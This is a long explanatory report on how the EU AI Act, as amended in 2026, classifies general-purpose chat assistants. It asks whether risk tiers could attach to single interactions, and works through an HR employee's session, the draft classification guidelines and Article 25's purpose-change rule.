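# Can regulatory risk tiers attach to single interactions with AI rather than to whole systems?

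## What is a risk tier, and what can it attach to?

A risk tier is a legal category, such as "high-risk", that decides which duties apply to a product or an activity. The best-known tiers for artificial intelligence (AI) are those in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act classifies AI systems mostly by the purpose their developer intends. This suits a program that only sorts job applications better than it suits a general chat assistant. Within ten minutes, one person can use the same assistant to translate a letter, rank job applicants and comment on a medical symptom, and the law treats those tasks very differently. One possible remedy is to assign a tier to each exchange instead of to the whole assistant. Whether that could work depends partly on what tiers are for and what legislators have attached them to so far.

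### Why legislators use tiers

Legal duties take time and money, so tiers let legislators demand more where they expect more harm. Rules strict enough for a surgical robot would be excessive for a spam filter. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) match the Act's levels to three ways of managing risk. Legislators can avoid a risk by banning the practice, reduce it to an acceptable level through mandatory requirements, or accept it where regulation would burden people more than it protected them. On this reading, legislators set a tier by weighing possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights against the system's purpose and the burden of regulating.

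The Act forbids AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The same emotion recognition software could therefore be forbidden or exempt, depending on its purpose.

Legislators also draw these categories in advance and in the abstract. Nobody measures the risk of each new product to find its tier, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission has never published a specific method for doing so. Broad categories are easy to apply and fairly predictable, but coarse. They also give companies a reason to seek the lowest tier available. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose measurements that make a system look safer than it is, and there is no obvious reason why this couldn't also happen with smaller units.

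### Five units of classification

The unit of classification is the thing a tier attaches to. There are at least five candidates.

A model is the trained component that does the computing. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOPs) belongs in its "systemic risk" tier, however customers later use it.

A system is the finished product that people use, such as a recruitment package that sorts CVs. Most of the Act's tiers attach here.

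A use is the application of a system to some purpose by a person or body, such as live facial recognition by police in public places. Under the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each use, even though the software stays the same. The court or authority must limit the use to the period, place and persons strictly necessary. In an emergency, police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the authorisation is refused they must stop at once and delete the results.

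An interaction is one exchange, or a short run of exchanges, between a person and an AI system on one task. If risk tiers attached to interactions, a request to rank five applicants might carry duties that a translation request a minute earlier did not. A session is a continuous period of use that may contain several interactions with different purposes.

A company can be the unit too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows small and medium-sized firms, and firms that have slightly outgrown that class, to supply simplified technical documentation. A small firm's CV sorter is still high-risk, but it needs less paperwork because of the firm's size. A single law can therefore combine several units.

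The five also begin to exist at different times. An inspector can examine a model, a system or a company before any customer uses the product. A use starts later, though whoever plans it can usually describe it beforehand. An interaction may last seconds, and nobody can describe it in advance. This matters because a provider has to perform many of the Act's heaviest duties before it sells anything.

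### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

Providers and deployers carry most of the duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. The company behind a chat assistant is a provider, and an employer whose staff use it for work is a deployer.

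High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before the provider supplies them. Providers often do this check themselves. According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, of the systems that count as high-risk because of their listed use, only biometric ones currently involve independent assessment bodies, so the maker of a CV sorter checks its own product.

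The European Commission's *AI Act* overview presents the tiers as a four-level pyramid with prohibited practices at the top. The Commission counts nine such practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban attaches to both systems and uses. A provider breaks it by supplying a system intended to generate such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so a customer can break the ban with an image generator that was lawfully supplied.

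Below the bans come high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into this tier. The first is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws that includes those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is itself a product under one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed the route somewhat. AI that serves only convenience, automation or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. The amendment also removed machinery from the direct route, and the Commission is to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

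The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. The Act exempts a listed system from the tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because its provider intends it only for a narrow procedural task or for work that prepares an assessment. A provider using this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating their personal characteristics by automated processing of their data.

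A high-risk classification by either route requires risk management, quality criteria for training data, technical documentation, cybersecurity, a quality-management system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Most of these duties are designed for a stable product with an organisation responsible for it.

Transparency duties come next. For example, providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. The Commission's pyramid puts these duties at a "limited risk" level, but Gasiola and colleagues leave that level out because some legal scholars deny that it is separate. Those scholars have a point, since marking duties depend on what a system produces, and a high-risk system can also produce synthetic text.

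For everything else, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct. This remainder is usually called "unregulated," which is nearly right, although providers and deployers at every level must take some measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

The pyramid does not cover general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The large language models behind chat assistants are examples. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service that now covers the 2026 changes, explains that the Act regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. A model enters the systemic-risk tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs is presumed to qualify, but according to Technology's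 Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), its provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do. Providers in this tier must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models.

Under the Act, a chat assistant is legally distinct from the model inside it. The assistant is a "general-purpose AI system", a product that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. As a system, it has its own tier in the risk pyramid, which the model's tier does not determine. An assistant could run on a systemic-risk model and still count as minimal-risk.

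Supervision is divided in a similar way. If the same corporate group makes both the model and the assistant, the Commission's AI Office now supervises the provider, except in areas such as law enforcement and regulated products. A national authority supervises an unrelated employer that uses the assistant.

### The timetable

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament settled its position on Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) dates the Council's adoption to 29 June. These official records contradict the European Parliament's research service, which says legislators adopted the regulation on 29 May. The European Union signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its title, and published it on 24 July. It entered into force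 on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply.

The regulation postponed those duties mainly because the supporting material was not ready. European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and published the first standard only in October 2026. The new dates are as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
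|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; the Commission's power to enforce the duties on the most advanced models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; the marking duty for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
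| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

A system that reached the market before the relevant date comes under the AI Act's high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In December 2026, nobody yet has these duties for ranking job applicants with an assistant, but other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, already apply.

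### One session, four tasks

Suppose a human resources (HR) employee opens the general-purpose assistant her firm subscribes to. She asks it to translate a letter, then to summarise five CVs, then to rank the candidates. Finally, she mentions chest pain and asks whether she needs a doctor.

The translation is ordinary office work. It is not on the list of high-risk uses, and a regulator would normally have no reason to look at it.

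Using the assistant on the CVs falls under recruitment, one of the Annex III areas. A summary might count as preparation for a decision she will make herself, which would favour the exemption. But summarising also involves choosing what to include, and the profiling rule may apply if the assistant starts to evaluate the candidates as people. There is no sharp line between condensing a CV and assessing its author.

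The ranking looks much more serious. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The five candidates stand to lose from a bad answer, but they take no part in the conversation and may never learn that it happened.

When she asks about chest pain, the possible harm is physical, could come within hours, and would fall on the user herself. The relevant law, if any, is now medical-device law and the Annex I route rather than the employment entry in Annex III. She is also asking for herself, and the Act places no deployer duties on a person who uses AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. Her employer's role was clear enough a minute ago but is now doubtful. The provider's duties do not depend on that exception.

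The model, the assistant, the provider and the employer were the same in all four tasks. A tier attached to any of them would apply to the whole session, so it will be too strict for the letter or too lenient for the ranking. The letter and the ranking can have different tiers only if tiers attach to the use or to the interaction.

That makes the smaller units attractive, but three separate questions should be settled before anyone adopts them. The first is whether the idea is coherent, since a single request may have no risk of its own if the harm appears only when an employer ranks thousands of people in the same way. The second is whether anyone could apply it, since a person or a system would have to recognise the ranking request as it arrives and then meet duties that legislators wrote for the months before a product launch. The third is which harms go uncovered if tiers stay where they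 are. Interaction-level tiers could be coherent but impossible to apply, and even if they were easy to apply, they might add nothing to the duties that providers and employers already have.

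## How does the EU AI Act classify a system that has many uses?

The EU AI Act classifies each system as a whole, as either high-risk or not, and for most systems the classification depends on the purpose the provider states. The provider must determine the classification before the first customer uses the system. An HR employee's later prompts don't change it unless someone changes the system's purpose so much that they become its provider under Article 25(1)(c). A chat assistant's instructions and sales pages are therefore the place to start when determining its tier.

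### The intended-purpose test

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Inspectors establish this from the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales material, statements, and technical documentation, so they don't have to determine anyone's private intentions.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Suppose a recruiter uses a program to rank CVs, but the program was sold for translating business letters. This misuse may be foreseeable, but it does not make the program high-risk. Foreseeable misuse matters mainly once a system is already classified as high-risk, because its provider must then allow for it in risk management.

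Both routes into the high-risk tier depend on a system's intended purpose. Article 6(1) covers regulated products and their safety components, and Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets this test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from them.

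Under the draft, a system falls within Annex III if its intended purpose includes even one listed use, however many harmless uses it also has. The provider must classify the system before supplying it, so it can be high-risk even if no customer has ever used it that way. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems, so a provider cannot leave the tier merely by promising that a human will make the final decision.

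The list in Annex III is exhaustive, and only the Commission can extend it, by a delegated act. Chat assistants are not on the list, so an assistant can count as high-risk under Annex III only if its provider intends it for a listed use.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples here come from the draft guidelines.

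| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Offering a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
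| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

The conditions for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory tasks matter most for office assistants. The two overlap, but a procedural task may take place during an assessment, while a preparatory task has to come before it. Whether a task counts as preparatory depends on its role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgement.

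Once a system meets a condition, nobody further assesses how dangerous it is, and the draft allows for some remaining risk. Under the draft, the conditions apply narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

Profiling always rules out the exemption. A system profiles someone only if it aims to evaluate something personal about them, such as their reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting how well they will do a job is. The people profiled need not be the ones the decision is about. In one of the draft's examples, a program that checks a firm's hiring decisions for inconsistencies loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

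The provider makes the assessment itself. It must write down the system's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition applies and why the system does no profiling. An authority can later disagree, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

The main difficulty for a general assistant is that the exemption applies to the whole system, even though its conditions concern tasks. In the draft's example, a tool that only writes job descriptions, from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen, is exempt. If the tool can also compare CVs with the description and recommend candidates, it is high-risk as a whole, even though writing the description is no more dangerous than before. Article 6(3) makes providers assess the system task by task, which is about as close as the high-risk rules come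 to grading tasks. But providers document this assessment before sale and reach one classification for the whole product.

### What the Act provides for general-purpose systems

The Act has few provisions on general-purpose systems as such, and they do not settle how to classify these systems. The definition in Article 3(66) covers systems that can serve many purposes, either directly or as part of other AI systems, but it has no rule for determining which of those purposes count as intended.

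Under Recital 85, general-purpose AI systems may serve as high-risk systems by themselves or as components of other high-risk systems, and their providers should cooperate closely with the providers of those high-risk systems. This wording suggests that a company further down the supply chain chooses the high-risk use.

Article 75(2), in the Act's 2024 text, slightly supports the opposite reading. It covers general-purpose systems that deployers *can* use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's requirements, the authority must work with the AI Office to evaluate it. This seems to imply that a general assistant may be subject to high-risk duties even with no second provider between it and the deployer. But the article is about supervision and doesn't establish when those duties arise.

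### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The Commission tries to fill this gap in paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft. Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of intended purpose and separates it from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and intended uses unambiguously, including every context they intend. Under paragraph 13, the provider classifies its own system and the authorities supervise. Paragraph 14 restates that deployers and others may take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

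Paragraph 12, the disputed one, applies when a provider's materials describe a system as suited to all sorts of work without consistently restricting it or ruling out high-risk uses. The European Commission would then count high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This holds "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, presentation or product positioning promote them. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials.

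Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, noted that paragraph 12 changed what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. Under the definition alone, a provider that never mentions recruitment can argue that it never intended its assistant for recruitment. Under paragraph 12, failing to mention recruitment counts against a provider that has advertised its product as fit for everything. This makes some sense, because help with "any task" ordinarily includes help with hiring.

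The draft also widens the evidence to include contracts, terms of service and usage policies. Article 3(12) does not name these, although "statements" may be broad enough to cover them.

Meeting the high-risk requirements on this basis would be demanding, and few companies would want to try. A system's intended purpose determines its tier, and authorities also use it to judge whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. A provider whose assistant is officially for everything would presumably have to show that it is accurate and properly supervised in recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and every other listed use.

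EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. No adopted version seems to have appeared by early December, so the Commission may still remove paragraph 12 of the draft.

### Three providers of the same assistant

Suppose three companies sell assistants built on the same model, all equally able to rank job applicants.

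Suppose Company A advertises "an assistant for all your work" and never mentions the listed high-risk uses. Under the draft, its assistant is high-risk because the presentation is broad, nothing excludes those uses, and it is easy to foresee that some customers will use it for hiring.

Company B forbids every Annex III use in its terms of service, but its website shows a manager shortlisting applicants with the assistant's help. The assistant is also high-risk, because the marketing contradicts the terms. It would be harder to classify if the website only promised help with "any task" and never showed recruitment. The company could then argue that it had not promoted any particular use. That argument would probably fail because, under the draft, the limits should appear in all the materials, not only in the terms.

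Company C excludes every listed use in its terms, instructions, sales pages and technical documentation, and has built its assistant to decline requests to rank applicants, so the assistant is not high-risk. If a customer bypasses this safeguard to rank people, that is misuse, and possibly a change of purpose for which the customer is responsible.

Company C has done more than paragraph 12 requires. The paragraph is about how a provider describes its limits and does not mention technical blocks, though a block surely helps because it makes the excluded use less feasible. Company C's position also has drawbacks, since the exclusions have to cover listed uses in eight areas and HR departments may prefer a rival that will help with hiring.

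### A purpose test or a capability test?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, wants the Commission to delete the paragraph's wording about feasible and foreseeable uses. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that a general-purpose system can serve many purposes, so no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. If a provider can avoid the high-risk tier only by preventing them all, then classification depends on what a system can do. BSA calls this a "capability test" and believes it would erase the Act's distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems.

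In its earlier response to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA argues that classification should take account of limits in contracts and acceptable-use policies. BSA would keep a system out of the high-risk tier if it is sold as general-purpose and clearly presented as not developed for particular high-risk uses. Whoever then uses the system for hiring would be responsible, since the original provider may be unable to control or even see that use.

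Abel Dantas, a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission's AI Office, thinks this misrepresents the draft. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, he points out that paragraph 12 covers a system that its provider presents as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit, not every capable model. He argues that providers can limit their systems and already do. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, even though the model has the information. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Forum, whose members also include OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

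Dantas's reading is closer to the text. A real capability test would treat Companies A, B and C alike, at least if Company C relied on its documents and did not change its software. Paragraph 12 separates them by what they tell customers. Under the draft, providers are to limit or exclude high-risk uses consistently in their materials, although BSA describes the paragraph as requiring them to prevent every such use.

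His comparison with bombs is weaker. Refusals don't always work even there, and bomb instructions are much easier to recognise than a high-risk use of a CV. Under the draft, the recruitment entry doesn't cover tools that help candidates tailor their own CVs. A candidate and a recruiter might paste in the same CV and ask how well it fits the same vacancy, and only the recruiter's request would be a high-risk use. Refusing only the recruiter would require information about who was asking and why, and refusing both would be needlessly unhelpful.

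Dantas also gives providers three choices: comply only for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version without the high-risk uses. The last two fit the draft. The first, though attractive, assumes that a tier can attach to part of an assistant, and nothing in paragraph 12 allows that.

A more serious problem is that paragraph 12 of the guidelines blurs intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, as the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) objects in its statement to the Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 treats the foreseeability of a use as a reason to include it in the intended purpose. A predictable request to rank applicants could therefore count as either, with opposite results for the provider.

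The two are consistent if foreseeability counts only when a provider has advertised a general product without consistent limits. A use the provider has properly excluded would then remain misuse, however predictable it is. The Commission probably means this, but the draft should say so explicitly. DIHK asks for sample wording, positive and negative examples, and a checklist of what a description of intended purpose must contain.

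The question affects banks mostly as customers. In its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) also complains of "classification by capability". It would presume a high-risk purpose only on positive evidence that the provider promotes or facilitates a high-risk use, so Company A's silence would not trigger the presumption. Technical restrictions would count in the provider's favour. AFME asks whether the tier should reflect the actual likelihood of high-risk use instead of a theoretical ability.

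AFME also wants a bank that puts a general system to a high-risk use to have only the duties it can reasonably fulfil, since the supplier controls the training data, the model's design and much of the testing. Each request is reasonable alone, but if the Commission granted both, a silent supplier would have no high-risk duties, its customer would have only those it could manage, and nobody would be accountable for the training data.

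*CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, summarises the position of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe). CDT Europe notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk on deployment even if the original provider never intended it. It wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer that changes the purpose takes over the provider's responsibilities. BSA also wants a clear handover of responsibilities.

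CDT Europe and BSA disagree about the exemptions. CDT Europe thinks some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the tier. People tend to trust automated advice too much, even when the decision is formally theirs. BSA wants to exempt tools whose output needs substantive human interpretation, including programs that sort applicants by whether they have the experience a recruiter specified. CDT Europe may now have more influence on such questions, since the Advisory Forum elected CDT Europe's deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, as one of two co-chairs in November, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

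### Systems made of several components

The draft mostly prevents providers from dividing an assistant into parts so that the high-risk tier covers only the part that ranks applicants and not the translator. Under paragraph 75, when several AI systems form a larger one and together serve a listed use, the European Commission would classify the combination as a single high-risk system. This also applies to AI agents that coordinate linked actions. The rule is meant to stop a provider from splitting a recruitment tool into harmless-looking pieces and claiming an exemption for each.

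Paragraph 90 applies the same reasoning to individual components. A program that turns scanned CVs into text would normally be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If it is connected to a program that scores the applicants, it loses the exemption because it becomes part of a system whose joint output materially influences a decision. Under paragraph 76, procedural or preparatory functions can still be exempt if they are "genuinely separable" and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

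It is unclear how useful this exception is, because nearly every component of a recruitment system feeds into another. DIHK calls "material influence" vague and fears that finding profiling in one component could make every connected component high-risk. AFME says paragraph 90 would catch ordinary text-recognition and translation tools.

BSA objects that a company could develop and sell a low-risk component, then take on high-risk duties because a customer built it into a hiring tool. Paragraph 75 can be read as classifying only the combination as high-risk, but paragraph 90 describes the component itself as high-risk. BSA is right that this fits badly with Article 25, which makes the company that changes a system's purpose responsible as its provider.

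Under AFME's narrower proposal, the high-risk requirements would apply to the relevant subsystem and its interfaces, but not to all the surrounding software. In its example, a bank's assistant gathers documents, notes what is missing and drafts a credit memo for human review, while a separate model, audited on its own, assesses creditworthiness. Only the credit model would be high-risk. The tier would then attach to part of the product rather than the whole, but still to a part designed and documented in advance.

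### Three tasks from the example session

The HR employee's first request, to translate a letter, is fairly easy to classify. Annex III has no entry for translation, and a program sold only for translating business letters would not be high-risk. The classification could change if the letter were an applicant's reference and the translation went straight into a scoring system.

The CV summaries are much harder to classify because the draft supports both answers. It exempts a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a searchable database, though it calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. It also treats purely descriptive analysis of applications, such as sorting degrees into standard categories, as preparatory. A summary that listed each candidate's jobs, dates and qualifications would look similar.

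However, under the draft, a preparatory task may produce only general input to a human assessment, such as references to the law. A CV summary is about one applicant, so it may not qualify. AFME objects to this restriction, and BSA has asked the Commission to confirm that ordinary summarising tools do not materially influence decisions, which suggests that BSA considers the point unsettled.

Whether the exemption applies probably depends on the content of the summary. "Six years in payroll, two at her present firm" is factual, while "Experienced, but lacks leadership potential" evaluates the candidate and is very likely profiling as well. An assistant can write either in response to the same request, so a provider that wanted the exemption would have to ensure that the assistant wrote only factual summaries.

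Ranking the five candidates is a high-risk use. The draft lists as high-risk a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces rankings such as "top 5 candidates". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. No exemption applies, because ranking people by suitability involves judging them.

These answers apply only to tools that do one job. The employee has a general assistant, whose tier depends on which company sold it.

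| Task | Tool sold only for this task | Company A's assistant | Company C's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | Not high-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Summarise five CVs | Exempt if factual, high-risk if evaluative | High-risk | Not high-risk, if C excludes evaluative summaries and can rely on the exemption for factual ones |
| Rank five candidates | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk; the assistant should refuse |

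Company A's customer is therefore using a high-risk system even while she translates her letter. Company C's customer is using a system outside the high-risk tier even if she gets around the refusal and ranks the five candidates, at least until someone invokes the purpose-change rule.

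## Can one user's task turn a general assistant into a high-risk system?

A single user's task can turn a general assistant into a high-risk system under the purpose-change rule in Article 25(1)(c) if the task changes the assistant's intended purpose. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general assistant clearly makes such a change. It is much less clear whether an HR employee does so by asking the assistant to rank five candidates. If she does, her employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it should have fulfilled before she made the request.

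### What the rule requires

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the Act as amended in July 2026. Under *Article 25* of that text, the rule applies to any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that modifies the intended purpose of a system already on the market or in service, if the system was not classified as high-risk before and the new purpose makes it high-risk under Article 6. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems, and it can apply even if nobody alters the software.

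Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the intended purpose of Company A's assistant already includes recruitment, so a customer who ranks applicants with it does not change that purpose and remains a deployer. Company C excluded recruitment everywhere, so a customer who does the same with its assistant may be changing the purpose. Customers therefore risk taking on more responsibility when a provider excludes high-risk uses more carefully.

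Whoever changes a system's purpose takes on a provider's obligations under Article 16. An employer who did this would have the same duties as the maker of a CV sorter, including technical documentation, a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database.

The original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendment made this duty more concrete by requiring the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

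The original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception cancels the whole paragraph of the law, including the sentence that ends the original provider's role. The legislators probably meant to cancel only the duty to help, since the exception goes on to mention cooperation and documentation.

A supplier that excluded high-risk uses may still have to cooperate under Article 25(4). A company that supplies a system or component for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and assistance it will give, and the paragraph has no exception for suppliers that excluded such uses. Daniel Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers it unclear whether the duty applies to them. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think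 tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or comments.

Company C's customer could therefore have to document a model that it did not train and cannot inspect, perhaps without any help from Company C. Company C might not know that the customer is ranking people, because the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell it. In practice, the customer's only option would be to stop ranking people, so the rule would work much like a ban for that customer.

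### The employee who screens CVs

Luca Bertuzzi, a correspondent for the news service MLex, described in January 2025 how an employer might accidentally become a provider. In his example, published in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant, Copilot, but one employee screens CVs with it without the managers' knowledge. A rejected applicant then requests her personal data under data-protection law and discovers that the firm used an AI system without the required checks. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

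Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Bertuzzi that these provisions could be a "massive time bomb" and called them "untidy and too broad". Victoria Hordern of Taylor Wessing said that companies know their staff may use AI in forbidden ways and try to prevent it through policies and training. Neither lawyer established that one employee's misuse would trigger the provisions, and Bertuzzi left the question open.

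Other lawyers disagree about the employer's role. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose assistant decides its specific use, so the user defines the intended purpose and may take on a provider's obligations. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose by what the *provider* intends. The argument holds only if the user has already become the provider, which is the point in dispute.

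The law firm Heuking takes a milder view in *AI ACT: Should ChatGPT be classified as High-Risk AI?* (2025). It regards reviewing applications with ChatGPT as a high-risk use, but discusses only the employer's duties as a deployer. The employer must assign qualified people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform its workers and the applicants. An ordinary employer could do all of this, but if it is only a deployer and the assistant's maker has ruled out its use for recruitment, nobody is responsible for the conformity assessment.

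There is also a good case that the employee in Bertuzzi's example does not change Copilot's intended purpose. Using Copilot outside that purpose is misuse, and Article 25(1)(c) requires someone to *modify* the purpose. If any forbidden high-risk use also modified the purpose, there would be little point in distinguishing misuse from modification. Taken too far, though, this argument would mean that an employer could rank every applicant with Copilot for years and avoid the rule by never writing the practice down.

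### A recruiting tool, an HR department and a university

Schnurr's cases all start from a chat assistant that its provider has not marketed as high-risk.

In the clearest case, a company licenses the assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool uses the company's prompt template to send the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs, then returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Although the assistant is technically unchanged, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has decided what its tool is for.

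Schnurr then supposes that a company licenses the assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but may ask the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is connected closely enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

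The draft guidelines help with part of this case. The purpose-change rule refers to Article 6 as a whole, including its exemptions, so an exempt task should not trigger it. A purely factual summary may therefore leave the assistant outside the high-risk tier.

Comparing candidates is riskier. Under the European Commission's draft, software that merely displays an unaltered employment history would not be high-risk, but software that assesses how well a candidate's experience matches the selection criteria would be. The AI Act Service Desk's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that searches for people who meet criteria such as years of experience and produces a shortlist. The tool is high-risk even though the recruiter chose the criteria. Asking for a table of the five candidates' degrees and dates would probably be acceptable, but asking which of them meet the requirements probably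 would not.

In the university case, teaching staff ask the assistant to draft assignments and exam exercises from course materials. It also writes sample solutions, which the staff use to grade students' answers by hand. Schnurr again finds it unclear whether this use makes the assistant high-risk, because these tasks support an activity in one of the Annex III areas without carrying it out.

This case looks easier than the HR one. The draft exempts, as preparatory, a tool that generates questions and topics for an educator to use when assessing whether a student is ready for a particular level of education. Drafting exam exercises is similar. Sample solutions are closer to grading, since an error in one could lower many students' marks, but they don't evaluate any particular student. The university's argument would be much weaker if staff pasted in students' answers and asked for marks.

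Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's proportionate approach. The concern is reasonable because general assistants are meant for many kinds of work and most large employers have an HR department. He also asks who is responsible when an AI agent takes on high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

### Why there is no baseline

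Changes are easier to identify when a system is already high-risk. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that has passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then adds attendance data and uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion. An inspector can compare the new use with the assessment and see that it goes beyond what was assessed.

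A general assistant outside the high-risk tier has never undergone a conformity assessment. Nobody has recorded which tasks it was tested for, on whose data, or within what limits. An inspector has only the provider's terms, instructions and advertising, which may describe the purpose as helping with work in general. With a purpose that broad, it is hard to tell when someone has departed from it.

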